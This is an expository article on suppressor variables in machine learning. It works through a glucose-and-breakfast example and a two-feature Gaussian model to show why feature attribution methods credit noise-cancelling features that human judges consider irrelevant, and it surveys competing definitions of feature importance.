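# Suppressor variables and the disagreement between model attributions and human judgment

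## How a feature with no signal of its own can improve a prediction

A suppressor variable has no relation to an outcome on its own, but it improves predictions of that outcome by helping to remove noise from another measurement. Economists and psychologists described the effect around 1940, and it is now a problem in machine learning for people trying to explain a trained model's predictions. The model's inputs, such as pixels, words or laboratory values, are its features, and the quantity it learns to predict is its target. A feature attribution method scores how important each feature is to the model or to one of its predictions, and people compare these scores with their own sense of what should matter. A suppressor can get a high score even though an expert would call it irrelevant, and the model is right to use it.

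### Breakfast and the glucose test

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes. The patient should have fasted but ate breakfast. In their simplified model of the test,

reading = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes. Carbohydrate intake averages 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and it has the same distribution in patients with and without the disease. Someone who knew only what each patient had eaten could therefore do no better than say "15 percent" every time.

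If a patient with a reading of 125 ate nothing, the formula gives an expected reading of 85 without diabetes and 125 with it. The observed value matches the expected reading for a diabetic and is four standard deviations above that for a healthy patient, so the probability of diabetes is 99.8 percent. If the patient ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, breakfast accounts for 40 points of the reading. A healthy patient should then read 125 and a diabetic one 165, so the probability drops to less than one in ten thousand. A doctor who knew the reading but nothing about breakfast would estimate about 7 percent, which is far too low for the fasting patient.

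The best possible rule that uses only the reading misclassifies about 5 percent of patients. A rule that first subtracts 0.4 points from the reading for every gram of carbohydrate misclassifies about 1.5 percent.

Marginal association is dependence between a feature and the target when no other features are considered. Breakfast and diabetes have no marginal association. Conditional association is dependence between a feature and the target given the values of other features. Suppose the doctor pulls the files of all patients whose reading was 125. According to the formula, the patients in this group without diabetes ate 80 grams on average, while those with diabetes ate 30. The averages differ because a big breakfast can explain the high reading without diabetes.

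Breakfast is a suppressor in this example because it has no association with the target on its own but improves the prediction by removing noise from the glucose reading. The reading is a collider, a variable with two causes (here diabetes and breakfast). Knowing a collider's value makes its causes dependent on each other even if they were independent before, which is why the pile of files shows a pattern that the whole patient population does not.

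A model can use one feature to remove irrelevant variation from another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is as important as adding up separate clues, which is how people tend to picture a model with many features. Its medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model has to know the patient's age to tell whether a given pressure is unusual. For images, *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that background regions that reveal the lighting could play the same role. Both examples illustrate how suppression might arise, but neither includes a measurement of how much a real model relies on it.

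### Why an unexpected feature looks like a fault

When an attribution highlights something odd, people usually suspect that the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data through a link that may not hold elsewhere. This suspicion is often sensible. Suppose one photo agency supplies most of the horse pictures in a training set and prints its name in the corner of each. A model can then recognise horses by the agency's name, but it will do worse on horses photographed by anybody else.

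Behind this shortcut stands a confounder, meaning a common cause of a feature and the target. Which agency a picture came from affects both whether the name is in the corner and how likely it is that the picture shows a horse. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, draw the causal diagrams of confounding and suppression side by side, and the difference lies in the direction of the arrows. For the two examples above they look like this:

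- Confounder: agency's name ← agency → horse in the picture
- Suppressor: breakfast → glucose reading ← diabetes

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which is why the agency's name and the horse are correlated in the raw data. In the suppressor diagram, breakfast and diabetes both affect the reading, and they are unrelated until we condition on it.

A watermark could in principle be either a confounder or a suppressor. It would be a suppressor if it appeared equally often on pictures with and without horses but brightened the pixels underneath it, because a model that detected the watermark could then correct those pixels. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attribution methods might still give such a watermark a high score, but this would not amount to shortcut learning. The watermark would be a nuisance that may degrade the model's performance. A heat map, the usual display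 for image attributions, shows important pixels in bright colours and could look the same for a confounder and a suppressor. Wilming and colleagues note that attribution methods do not in practice distinguish the two. Someone with access to the training data can at least check whether the watermark is more common on horse pictures, which the heat map alone does not show.

Haufe and colleagues describe a hypothetical radiologist who learns which features a model used to diagnose cancer. The radiologist will probably trust the model if it relied on tissue that looks cancerous, but may dismiss it as wrong if the highlighted features are known to have no association with cancer. That reaction would be understandable, but the example isn't evidence of how often radiologists reason this way. The same ambiguity affects checks for discrimination. A high score for a patient's gender might mean that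 the model treats men and women differently for no good reason, or that it is removing gender-related variation from another measurement.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Deleting the agency's name from the horse pictures reduces accuracy somewhat on the training set and probably improves it somewhat everywhere else. But removing breakfast from the glucose model roughly triples its error rate and has no benefit, as long as the test stays the same.

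That last condition matters because a suppressor can also make a model's predictions worse. If the clinic switched to a test that reports on the same scale but does not respond to breakfast, the old model would still subtract 0.4 points per gram from each reading, and it would miss about seven in ten diabetics. So the person who is uneasy about breakfast is partly right, because the model does depend on a relationship that might change. But that relationship is between breakfast and the test, not between breakfast and diabetes.

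### Horst's suppressors and Conger's

The psychologist Paul Horst gave suppressors their name in 1941, in *The prediction of personal adjustment* (Horst, Wallin and Guttman). According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), he noticed that a variable with no correlation with the outcome can improve the prediction through its correlation with other predictors. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the observation to Mendershausen, who wrote of "clearing variates" in 1939.

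Pandey and Elliott also report Horst's distinction between prediction variables, which have an appreciable correlation with the outcome, and suppression variables, which have a negligible correlation with the outcome but a substantial one with the prediction variables. Most prediction variables mix a relevant part with an irrelevant part, and a suppression variable that tracks the irrelevant part lets the analyst subtract it. Horst therefore expected that, in general, prediction variables would receive positive weights and suppression variables negative ones.

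Horst's 1966 example of pilots fits this account well. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with how well pilots navigated, but it did correlate with their measured technical ability, which predicted navigation. Adding the verbal score to the technical score improved the prediction substantially, and the verbal score received a negative weight. A natural reading is that the technical score partly reflected skill with words. If two candidates have the same technical score, the one with the weaker verbal score then probably has more of the technical ability that navigation requires. Likewise, if two patients have the same glucose reading, the one who ate less is more likely to be diabetic.

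In 1974 Conger defined a suppressor more broadly, as a variable that increases the regression weights of other variables when it is included, regardless of its own weight or its correlation with the target. This definition includes variables that predict the target by themselves. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, work through the cases with small numerical examples. In every example the first feature correlates at 0.44 with the target and at 0.60 with the second feature, and only the second feature's correlation with the target varies. The weights below are for variables rescaled to the same spread, and the last column follows from the same correlations.

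| Case | Second feature's correlation with target | Weight of first feature | Weight of second feature | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (no suppression) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Negative suppression | 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 | 24% |
| Classical suppression | 0.00 | 0.69 | −0.41 | 30% |
| Reciprocal suppression | −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 | 53% |

The first feature alone explains 19 percent of the variance. Adding a second feature that has a correlation of 0.33 with the target hardly helps, because most of what it contributes is already in the first. Adding instead a feature that has no correlation with the target raises the figure to 30 percent. Anyone who screens features by their individual correlation with the target would therefore keep the nearly useless feature and discard the useful one.

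Classical suppression is Horst's case, where the suppressor's correlation with the target is zero or nearly so. In negative suppression, the second feature correlates positively with the target but receives a negative weight, which can be just as puzzling to someone reading the weights. In reciprocal suppression, both features predict the target on their own and each strengthens the other. Martin and Haufe's definition is broader than Conger's in one respect, since it includes any feature connected to the target by a causal path that contains a collider, even if the feature is also informative. They say the older definitions partly contradict one another.

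How common suppressors are depends on the definition used. Classical suppressors are the clearest test case for disagreements between attributions and people, because a person who says "this feature tells you nothing about the target" is correct when the feature is considered alone. From here on, "suppressor" means a classical suppressor unless otherwise qualified.

### Faithful and implausible

Researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people expect or would have marked. Researchers can measure plausibility by comparing the attribution with human rationales, the words or image regions that a person marks as the reason for a label. Wilming and colleagues point out that faithfulness has no single agreed definition. The most common test of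 it is to remove a feature and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

By that test, breakfast matters a great deal to the glucose model. Shapley values, the attribution method that Martin and Haufe examine, give the same result. The method, which comes from game theory, reveals the features one at a time, records how much each moves the predicted probability, and averages those changes over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders, so the calculation for the fasting patient with a reading of 125 is short.

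Before any feature is revealed, the probability of diabetes is 15 percent. If breakfast is revealed first, the probability doesn't change, and the glucose reading then raises it to 99.8 percent, so the reading is credited with the full 85-point increase. If the reading is revealed first, the probability falls to 7 percent, because 125 is unremarkable for someone who has eaten an average breakfast. Learning that this patient ate nothing then raises it by 92 points. Averaged over the two orders, breakfast receives a score of about 46 points and the glucose reading about 39.

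The attribution therefore assigns the skipped breakfast a larger contribution to the diagnosis than it assigns the blood test. This accurately describes how the model's prediction depends on its inputs, though whether that is enough to call breakfast "important" is disputed. But it looks absurd as an explanation of why this patient has diabetes. The same problem appears across all patients. In Martin and Haufe's plot of the scores, large breakfasts go with a lower probability of diabetes, so a reader who took the plot at face value would conclude that carbohydrates protect against the disease.

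The doctor would prefer an attribution that gave all the credit to the glucose reading, so it would score higher on plausibility, even though it would describe the model less accurately.

Whether doctors find breakfast a plausible feature depends on what they are asked. A good doctor tells the patient to fast because breakfast affects the glucose reading, and would mention breakfast if asked what they need to know to interpret the test. But if asked to mark the finding that shows the patient has diabetes, doctors would mark only the glucose reading. Human rationales are closer to answers to this second request. The glucose example is also unusually easy, because it has only two features and the mechanism is familiar. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, nobody can be expected to work out which patch of background is correcting for the light.

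Attributions and people also disagree for reasons unrelated to suppression. The model may have learned a shortcut, the attribution method may misrepresent what the model does, or the annotator may have missed an informative feature. A formula with two features can show that suppression can cause such a disagreement, but not what share of disagreements it causes in practice. If the share is small, researchers can keep treating an implausible attribution as a warning sign and accept an occasional false alarm. If it is large, a score that ranks models by how closely their attributions match human rationales will penalize some of them for removing noise well.

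## Theory: what the best model does and what attribution methods report

The glucose example has units and a base rate that obscure some very simple arithmetic. Without them, two features are enough. Let y be the target and d a disturbance unrelated to y, and suppose

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers y exactly. The best linear model therefore gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1, even though x₂ alone is useless for predicting y.

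Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn brain researchers against a common inference. A researcher trains a classifier on brain recordings and concludes that the sensors with large weights picked up the activity of interest. But suppose x₁ comes from a sensor that records this activity mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and x₂ from one that records only the heartbeat. Both sensors get weights of the same size. Two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the sensors picked up the activity. A surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

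In another example from the same paper, a classifier detects the brain's response to a stimulus by comparing activity after the stimulus with activity just before it. The earlier interval may get a large weight, even though the response hasn't happened yet.

A suppressor's weight can be any size. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula, in which the weight depends on how strongly the disturbance appears in each feature. If the second sensor picks up the heartbeat at a tenth of the strength, so that x₂ = d/10, its weight has to be −10 to cancel the same noise. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) makes the more general point that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. The weights have to cancel the disturbance,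 which fixes their ratio, so the strength of the signal only sets their overall scale.

### The two-feature Gaussian problem

Two sensors rarely record exactly the same noise. In a more realistic version, which Haufe and colleagues introduced and Wilming and colleagues later used to analyse about a dozen attribution methods, the target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability and

x₁ = y + n₁

x₂ = n₂

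The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. They are independent of y, so x₂ has no marginal association with the target.

To find the best model, start with what x₂ reveals about the noise in x₁. For correlated Gaussian variables, the expected value of n₁ given n₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·n₂. Subtracting this estimate from x₁ gives

f(x) = x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂ = y + r,

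where r is the noise that remains, with variance s₁²(1 − c²). This remaining noise is uncorrelated with x₂, which for Gaussian variables means that it is independent of x₂. So someone who knows f learns nothing more about y from x₂, and the best rule is to guess +1 when f is positive and −1 when it is negative. The optimal weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. The weight on x₂ is zero only if the two noise terms are uncorrelated.

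If s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weight on x₂ is −1.012 times the weight on x₁. With these values, a classifier that uses only x₁ misclassifies 13.2 percent of cases, and one that uses only x₂ misclassifies 50 percent, which is chance level. Using both features lowers the error rate to 3.1 percent, because the correction reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288.

To compare the methods, suppose x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −0.8. Based on x₁ alone, the probability that y = +1 is 62 percent. Given x₂, however, the noise in x₁ is probably about −0.81. Subtracting that noise gives 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01, almost exactly the value expected when y = +1. Using both variables therefore raises the probability to 99.9 percent.

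### Why the weights alone cannot identify a suppressor

A suppressor's weight can be positive or negative, depending on the sign of the noise correlation, though Horst expected it to be negative. In Haufe and colleagues' numerical example, the noise in the two features tends to move in opposite directions, so adding the features cancels it. The best weights are both positive, and the suppressor's is twice the informative feature's. In their simulated sample, the informative feature has a correlation of 0.83 with the target, the suppressor 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92.

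Some of that difference in size comes from the units. If we rescale both features to have the same spread, the suppressor's weight falls from twice the informative feature's weight to 0.43 times it. In the running example, it falls to 0.53 times. In this two-feature problem, the rescaled ratio always has the same size as the correlation between the features, so the suppressor's weight is always the smaller of the two. Rescaling is worth doing before comparing weights, but it doesn't bring the suppressor's weight to zero.

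Someone looking for informative features among the large weights can also miss one. Suppose that x₂ contains some signal, so that x₂ = 0.632·y + n₂, with the noise unchanged. Used alone, x₂ now classifies 81 percent of cases correctly, but its optimal weight is essentially zero. Its signal and its usefulness for cancelling noise push the weight in opposite directions, and at this signal strength the two effects offset each other.

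With a much weaker signal, say x₂ = 0.1·y + n₂, the weight on x₂ is −0.95 times the weight on x₁, which is a case of negative suppression. The argument therefore doesn't require the suppressor to be completely unassociated with the target.

The weights alone cannot show whether a feature is informative or only cancels noise. Suppose that in another data set the noise terms are independent and equally large, and y enters x₁ with a coefficient of 1 and x₂ with a coefficient of −1.012. The best weights are again 1 and −1.012, but x₂ is now informative, slightly more so than x₁. A method that examines only the trained model has to give x₂ the same score in both data sets, because the model is the same.

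### What the attribution methods report

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the weights, here 1 and −1.012. Kindermans and colleagues show that two popular methods for visualising image classifiers, DeConvNet and Guided BackProp, also give the weights for a linear model.

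LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") generates artificial inputs near the case in question, runs the model on them, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and reports the coefficients of this simple model as the explanation. If the original model is linear, the fit roughly reproduces it. Wilming and colleagues cite a proof by Garreau and von Luxburg that, with Gaussian sampling, LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the model's gradient. LIME therefore gives x₂ a score for the same reason the gradient does.

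Integrated gradients compares the case with a baseline input, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the total change in that feature. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the average is simply the weight:

score of feature j = weight of feature j × (its value − its baseline value)

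With a baseline of zero, the scores in the example are 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 for x₁ and −1.012 × (−0.8) = 0.81 for x₂. They add up to the model's output, 1.01, as they should. The formula in Wilming and colleagues' paper contains squared inputs, which would suit a model with squared terms but not a linear one. Their conclusion still holds, since x₂ gets a nonzero score unless it equals its baseline.

So 80 percent of the credit in this case goes to a feature that contains no information about the target on its own. To see where it comes from, suppose that y really is +1. Then x₁ = 0.2 is made up of a signal of 1 and noise of −0.8. The model's calculation is

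1 − 0.8 + 0.81 = 1.01

The noise in x₁ and the correction from x₂ almost cancel in the sum, but the attribution splits the sum by feature, so the noise goes into x₁'s score and the correction into x₂'s. Kindermans and colleagues describe the same problem for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output backwards and divides it among the inputs. For a linear model, the basic version of this method multiplies each feature by its weight, which again gives 0.20 and 0.81. They blame these uncancelled contributions for the noisy look of the method's heat maps.

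SHAP approximates Shapley values, and the result depends on how it handles features not yet revealed. The marginal version draws their values from the whole data set, ignoring any correlation with the revealed features. For a linear model, each feature's score is then its weight times its distance from its average. Both averages are zero here, so the scores are again 0.20 and 0.81. Over all cases, x₂ has the larger score about a quarter of the time. If we average the absolute scores, as people often do to rank features, x₂ gets about a third of the total.

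Conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation by filling in the missing features with values typical of cases that have the same revealed features. The glucose scores came from the same kind of calculation, and the suppressor keeps some credit here too. If x₂ is revealed first, x₁ gets the full 1.01. If x₁ is revealed first, it gets 0.23 and x₂ gets the other 0.78. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.62 for x₁ and 0.39 for x₂.

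Conditional SHAP can give x₂ a positive score even when the model makes no correction. If x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0, x₂ scores zero under marginal SHAP but 0.17 under conditional SHAP. This is because an x₁ of 1.5 would normally suggest that part of the reading is positive noise, and x₂ = 0 makes that less likely.

Some researchers apply Shapley values to the share of variance that a model explains instead of to individual predictions. Whether a suppressor then receives credit depends on how the values are calculated. In the running example, x₁ alone explains 56 percent of the variance in y, and both features together explain 78 percent. If we refit the model for each set of features, x₂ receives half of the 22-point increase. Wilming and colleagues also analyse a shortcut that avoids refitting by multiplying each feature's weight by its correlation with the target. This gives x₂ zero because x₂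 is uncorrelated with y.

Counterfactual explanations describe the smallest change to the input that would alter the model's decision. In a linear model the shortest route to the decision boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Here it lowers x₁ by 0.50 and raises x₂ by 0.50. (The coordinates printed in Wilming and colleagues' paper are not on the boundary, but they are right that the route changes the suppressor.)

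This describes the model accurately but is a poor guide to action. In the glucose example, the corresponding advice to a fasting diabetic would include eating a bigger breakfast. Changing the breakfast entry in the patient's file without changing the glucose reading could reverse the model's diagnosis. Actually eating the breakfast would also raise the reading, and the model would subtract that increase. Neither the edit nor the meal would affect whether the patient has diabetes.

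Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model performs. Shuffling x₁ raises the error rate from 3.1 to 50 percent. Shuffling x₂ raises it to 19.1 percent, which is higher than the 13.2 percent of a model without x₂. This happens because the model now subtracts a correction based on another case's x₂, which leaves the original noise in place and adds unrelated noise of the same size as the lost correction.

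| Method | What the numbers mean | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Weight, up to a common scale | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, marginal SHAP | Share of the output of 1.01 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Conditional SHAP | Share of the output of 1.01 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error rate over all cases | 46.9 points | 16.0 points |

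All of these numbers describe something true about the model or its performance, whether or not x₂ deserves to be called important.

### Why removal tests reward crediting the suppressor

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists two removal tests of faithfulness. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and "sufficiency" is the drop when only those features are kept. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses a related pair of curves, which it describes as common in the literature. The deletion curve tracks the output as features are removed in order of importance, and the insertion curve tracks it as they are added in that order. A good attribution should have a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve, so the final score is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

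These tests can give a higher score to a ranking that puts the suppressor first. In the example with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −0.8, setting x₂ to zero reduces the output from 1.01 to 0.20, while setting x₁ to zero reduces it only to 0.81. If both curves use zero as the replacement value, ranking x₂ first scores +0.30 and ranking x₁ first scores −0.30. An attribution that gave x₂ no credit would rank x₁ first and fail the test in this case.

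In the sufficiency test, we keep only x₂ and set x₁ to zero. The model still assigns a probability of 99.6 percent to y = +1, even though x₂ alone cannot predict the target. This output is misleading because the model is applying a correction to a measurement that has been removed.

The same thing happens when a test measures performance over the whole data set. Deleting x₂ raises the noise variance from 0.288 back to 0.8, an increase of c²s₁² = 0.512. Shuffling x₂ raises it by twice as much. As long as the noise terms are correlated, both tests count x₂ as important. Wilming and colleagues therefore suggest treating such tests as attribution methods themselves. The tests can't independently check whether crediting a suppressor was appropriate, because they credit it too.

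Removal tests could still catch an attribution that gave a high score to a feature with no influence on the model. But anyone who uses a removal test to compare attribution methods is assuming that a feature deserves credit for cancelling noise.

### The activation pattern

The best model's output, f = y + r, is independent of x₂. The average output is the same whether x₂ is high or low, because the model has already subtracted from x₁ any noise that x₂ reveals. Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that cases like this call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

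The activation pattern builds on this fact. Instead of reporting the weights, it reports the covariance of each feature with the model's output. For the weights 1 and −c·s₁/s₂, the covariance with x₁ is

1 + s₁² − (c·s₁/s₂)·(c·s₁·s₂) = 1 + s₁²(1 − c²),

where the leading 1 is the variance of y. The covariance with x₂ is

c·s₁·s₂ − (c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0

The pattern is therefore proportional to (1 + s₁²(1 − c²), 0), or (1.288, 0) in the running example. The second entry must be zero in the best model because, if the output were still correlated with x₂, a different weight on x₂ would remove more of the noise.

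The formula printed in Wilming and colleagues' paper omits the leading 1, which amounts to using the covariance of the noise instead of the covariance of the data. The difference is obvious when c = 1. The model can then recover y perfectly, but the printed formula would give the informative feature a score of zero as well.

Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper explains why the covariance is the right quantity for locating the signal. A classifier is a backward model, which estimates the target from the features. A forward model describes how the signal and noise produce the features. Converting the classifier into a forward model means writing each feature as a coefficient times the classifier's output, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output. The coefficient must then be the feature's covariance with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the running example the output's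 variance is also 1.288, so the coefficients are exactly 1 and 0, which are the amounts of y that went into x₁ and x₂.

Other methods that similarly average over the data also return zero for x₂. A marginal plot shows the model's average output among cases with a given value of a feature, and for x₂ it is a flat line. The better-known partial dependence plot instead has a slope of −1.012 for x₂, because it varies x₂ while drawing x₁ from the whole data set, which breaks the correlation between them. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009) introduced FIRM, the standard deviation of the values in a marginal plot, which is zero when the plot is flat. With a linear model and Gaussian data, FIRM is the activation pattern with each entry divided by the feature's standard deviation.

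Conditional SHAP uses the correlations and still credits x₂, so using them is not enough for a method to give x₂ zero. The methods that do return zero evaluate each feature on its own and do not measure what it adds once the others are known.

The activation pattern can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model leaves out x₂ and uses x₁ as its output. The weight on x₂ is zero, but x₂ shares noise with x₁ and so covaries with the output. The activation pattern, scaled as before, is now 1 for x₁ and 0.28 for x₂. Yet it gave x₂ no credit in the best model, which does use x₂. The FIRM paper presents the ability to pick up features that are not explicitly in the model as an advantage. This ability helps someone studying the data, but hardly helps someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature went missing.

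Haufe and colleagues warn about a milder form of the problem, in which a model doesn't remove all the noise it could and the features that record this noise show up in the pattern. Regularisation, which keeps weights small to avoid overfitting, can have this effect. In the running example, very strong regularisation pushes the weights towards those of the lazy model. Haufe and colleagues recommend checking how accurately a model predicts the target before interpreting its pattern.

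They also point out that for ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target. A researcher could therefore find the informative features without the model, by comparing each one with the target directly. The pattern is zero for x₂ because x₂ has zero covariance with the target, which is true whether or not anyone trains a model.

### From two features to brain recordings and deep networks

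Haufe and colleagues compared weights and patterns on 100 simulated data sets with 64 channels. The signal made up 10 percent of the data, a strong disturbance 60 percent and other noise the rest. They then correlated each result with the true distribution of the signal across the channels. The weights of a standard logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44. Two kinds of regularisation raised it to 0.65 and 0.76, but large weights remained in an area that contained only the disturbance. The activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. So did the plain covariance of each channel with the target, as expected from the least-squares result.

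The regularisation result matters because people often favour models with few non-zero weights, which they consider easier to interpret. Such a model may drop redundant features, but it must still keep the suppressor to predict well.

In real recordings the true distribution of the signal is unknown, but activation patterns and weights can be partly checked against the physics of the head. Haufe and colleagues analysed five minutes of electrical recordings from a person sitting with closed eyes in a parked car. They extracted five rhythmic components and tested whether a single source in the brain could have produced each one. The activation patterns correlated with the field of such a source at 0.96 to 0.98, while the weights correlated with it at 0.27 to 0.56. One person's recording is a small sample, but the gap is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

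Kindermans and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks. PatternNet works backwards through a network as a gradient does, but replaces each neuron's weights with a pattern estimated from data. PatternAttribution instead uses the product of weight and pattern. Both methods give x₂ a score of zero on the two-feature problem. For deep networks, they estimated the pattern separately for inputs that activate a neuron and inputs that don't, because a neuron that outputs zero for all negative values only has to cancel noise in the positive range.

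Kindermans and colleagues then examined VGG-16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each neuron they estimated which part of the input carried the signal, subtracted it, and measured how well the remainder predicted the neuron's output. In the first layer the weights gave a fairly useful estimate of the signal. In the higher layers the weights did little better than random directions, while the learned patterns did much better. They conclude that the need to cancel disturbances largely shapes the network's weights.

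The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because weights and patterns point in different directions whenever the inputs are correlated, even when all of them are informative and partly redundant. The experiment shows that the weights of a real image classifier are a poor guide to what its neurons detect, but not how much of the discrepancy comes from suppression.

They also ran a removal test, dividing each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replacing each patch with its average colour, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The version of their method with separate patterns for active and inactive neurons reduced the classifier's confidence fastest, by a large margin. The simple linear pattern did worse than the weights and beat only a random order. A removal test should penalise any method that gives noise-cancelling patches low scores, which would explain the linear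 pattern's poor result but not the other version's success. More likely, the linear pattern fits these neurons badly, since it also missed considerable information in the network's last layers.

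## Theory: what it should mean for a feature to be important

Attributing importance to a suppressor is a mistake only if suppressors are unimportant, and researchers disagree about whether they are. Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues hold that an important feature must be associated with the target on its own. For people who select features for models, a feature is important if the best possible prediction gets worse without it. Much of the work on Shapley values measures how the model's output depends on the feature, without reference to the target. Martin and Haufe add that the data and the model may not be enough to decide whether a feature is important, because the answer can depend on what causes what.

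### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues require attribution methods to have what they call the statistical association property, meaning that every feature a method marks as important has a marginal association with the target. A method can have this property and still overlook informative features, and even one that gave every feature a score of zero would have it. Haufe and colleagues therefore describe the property as necessary but not sufficient.

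Their argument starts from how people use attributions. A developer looking for confounders needs to find features associated with the target, since confounders create such associations. A biologist who follows up a highlighted gene expects it to be related to the disease. A bank that advises a rejected applicant to earn more assumes that a higher salary would make repayment more likely, not just improve the applicant's score. A suppressor fits none of these uses. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reflects this judgement in its title, where "false-positive attributions" include credit given to suppressors.

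The property is less helpful for choosing interventions than it seems, because it excludes only some of the useless targets for intervention. A glucose reading, for example, is strongly associated with diabetes, but changing the number on the lab report does not cure the disease.

For debugging, whether a suppressor should count as important depends on the bug. In the simplest case, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂. If the disturbance d disappears from both features, the model still recovers y. *Feature salience* similarly argues that a model trained to remove unwanted variation need not get worse on data without it. But if d disappears only from x₁, the model subtracts noise that is no longer in x₁. To anticipate this failure, a developer has to know that the model depends on x₂, but a method with the association property must give x₂ no credit.

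Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They say a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve developers, regulators and physicians at once. The property makes most sense as protection for people who will read a high score as evidence about the target.

### Strong relevance

In 1997 Ron Kohavi and George John addressed the more practical question of which measurements to keep. They called a feature strongly relevant if the target's probabilities given all the features change when that feature is left out. Removing such a feature loses information that the others cannot replace. A weakly relevant feature, such as one of two identical thermometer readings, can be dropped as long as the right other features stay. The suppressor in the two-feature Gaussian problem is strongly relevant, because the lowest possible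 error rate more than quadruples without it.

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, turn the same idea into an axiom. A feature's importance should be zero if and only if the feature has no conditional association with the target given all the others. They call the axiom minimal because it determines only which features get zero, not how the rest are ranked. One measure that satisfies it is the increase in mean squared error when we refit the best model without the feature.

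The motivating example from Reyero Lobo and colleagues is almost the reverse of suppression. Two features correlate at 0.6, and only the first determines the target. The second has a marginal association with the target because it correlates with the first, but it adds nothing once the first is known. SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's overall performance, still gives the second feature credit, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues warn that this can lead to false discoveries. The other group's definition permits these false discoveries from redundant features, while theirs permits the false positives from suppressors that the other group wants to prevent.

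The axiom has an awkward consequence for redundant features that do carry signal. If two features are near copies of each other, dropping either one barely affects prediction, so both score close to zero even when together they contain the whole signal. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that measures of this kind suit feature selection, where shared information is redundant. Someone interpreting a model of genes that rise and fall together may prefer to spread the credit over all the genes that carry the signal.

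However, spreading the credit still leaves some with a suppressor. Du and colleagues build on a formula that divides the variance explained by a linear regression among correlated features. In Nickerson and Brown's example of classical suppression, the two features together explain 30 percent of the variance. If we apply the formula to this example, the informative feature gets 24.8 percentage points and the suppressor gets 5.4, even though the suppressor carries no signal.

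### True to the model or true to the data

Another defence of crediting suppressors is that an attribution should describe the model, and the model depends on them. On this view the score is correct, and a reader who takes it as a statement about diabetes or cancer is misreading it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) gave this view a causal basis in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a property of an object in the world from the number given to the algorithm. The inputs cause the algorithm's output, whatever the causal relations in the world. We should therefore measure an input's effect as marginal SHAP does, by setting that input to a value and drawing the other inputs from their usual distribution, ignoring their correlation with it.

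Their example is a function that returns x₁, applied to data in which x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, conditional SHAP splits the credit equally and gives x₂ a score of 0.25, even though the function doesn't use x₂. Marginal SHAP gives x₂ zero. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) makes a related criticism using the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The conditional scores for this function contain terms that depend on the correlation between the features, which is not part of the function.

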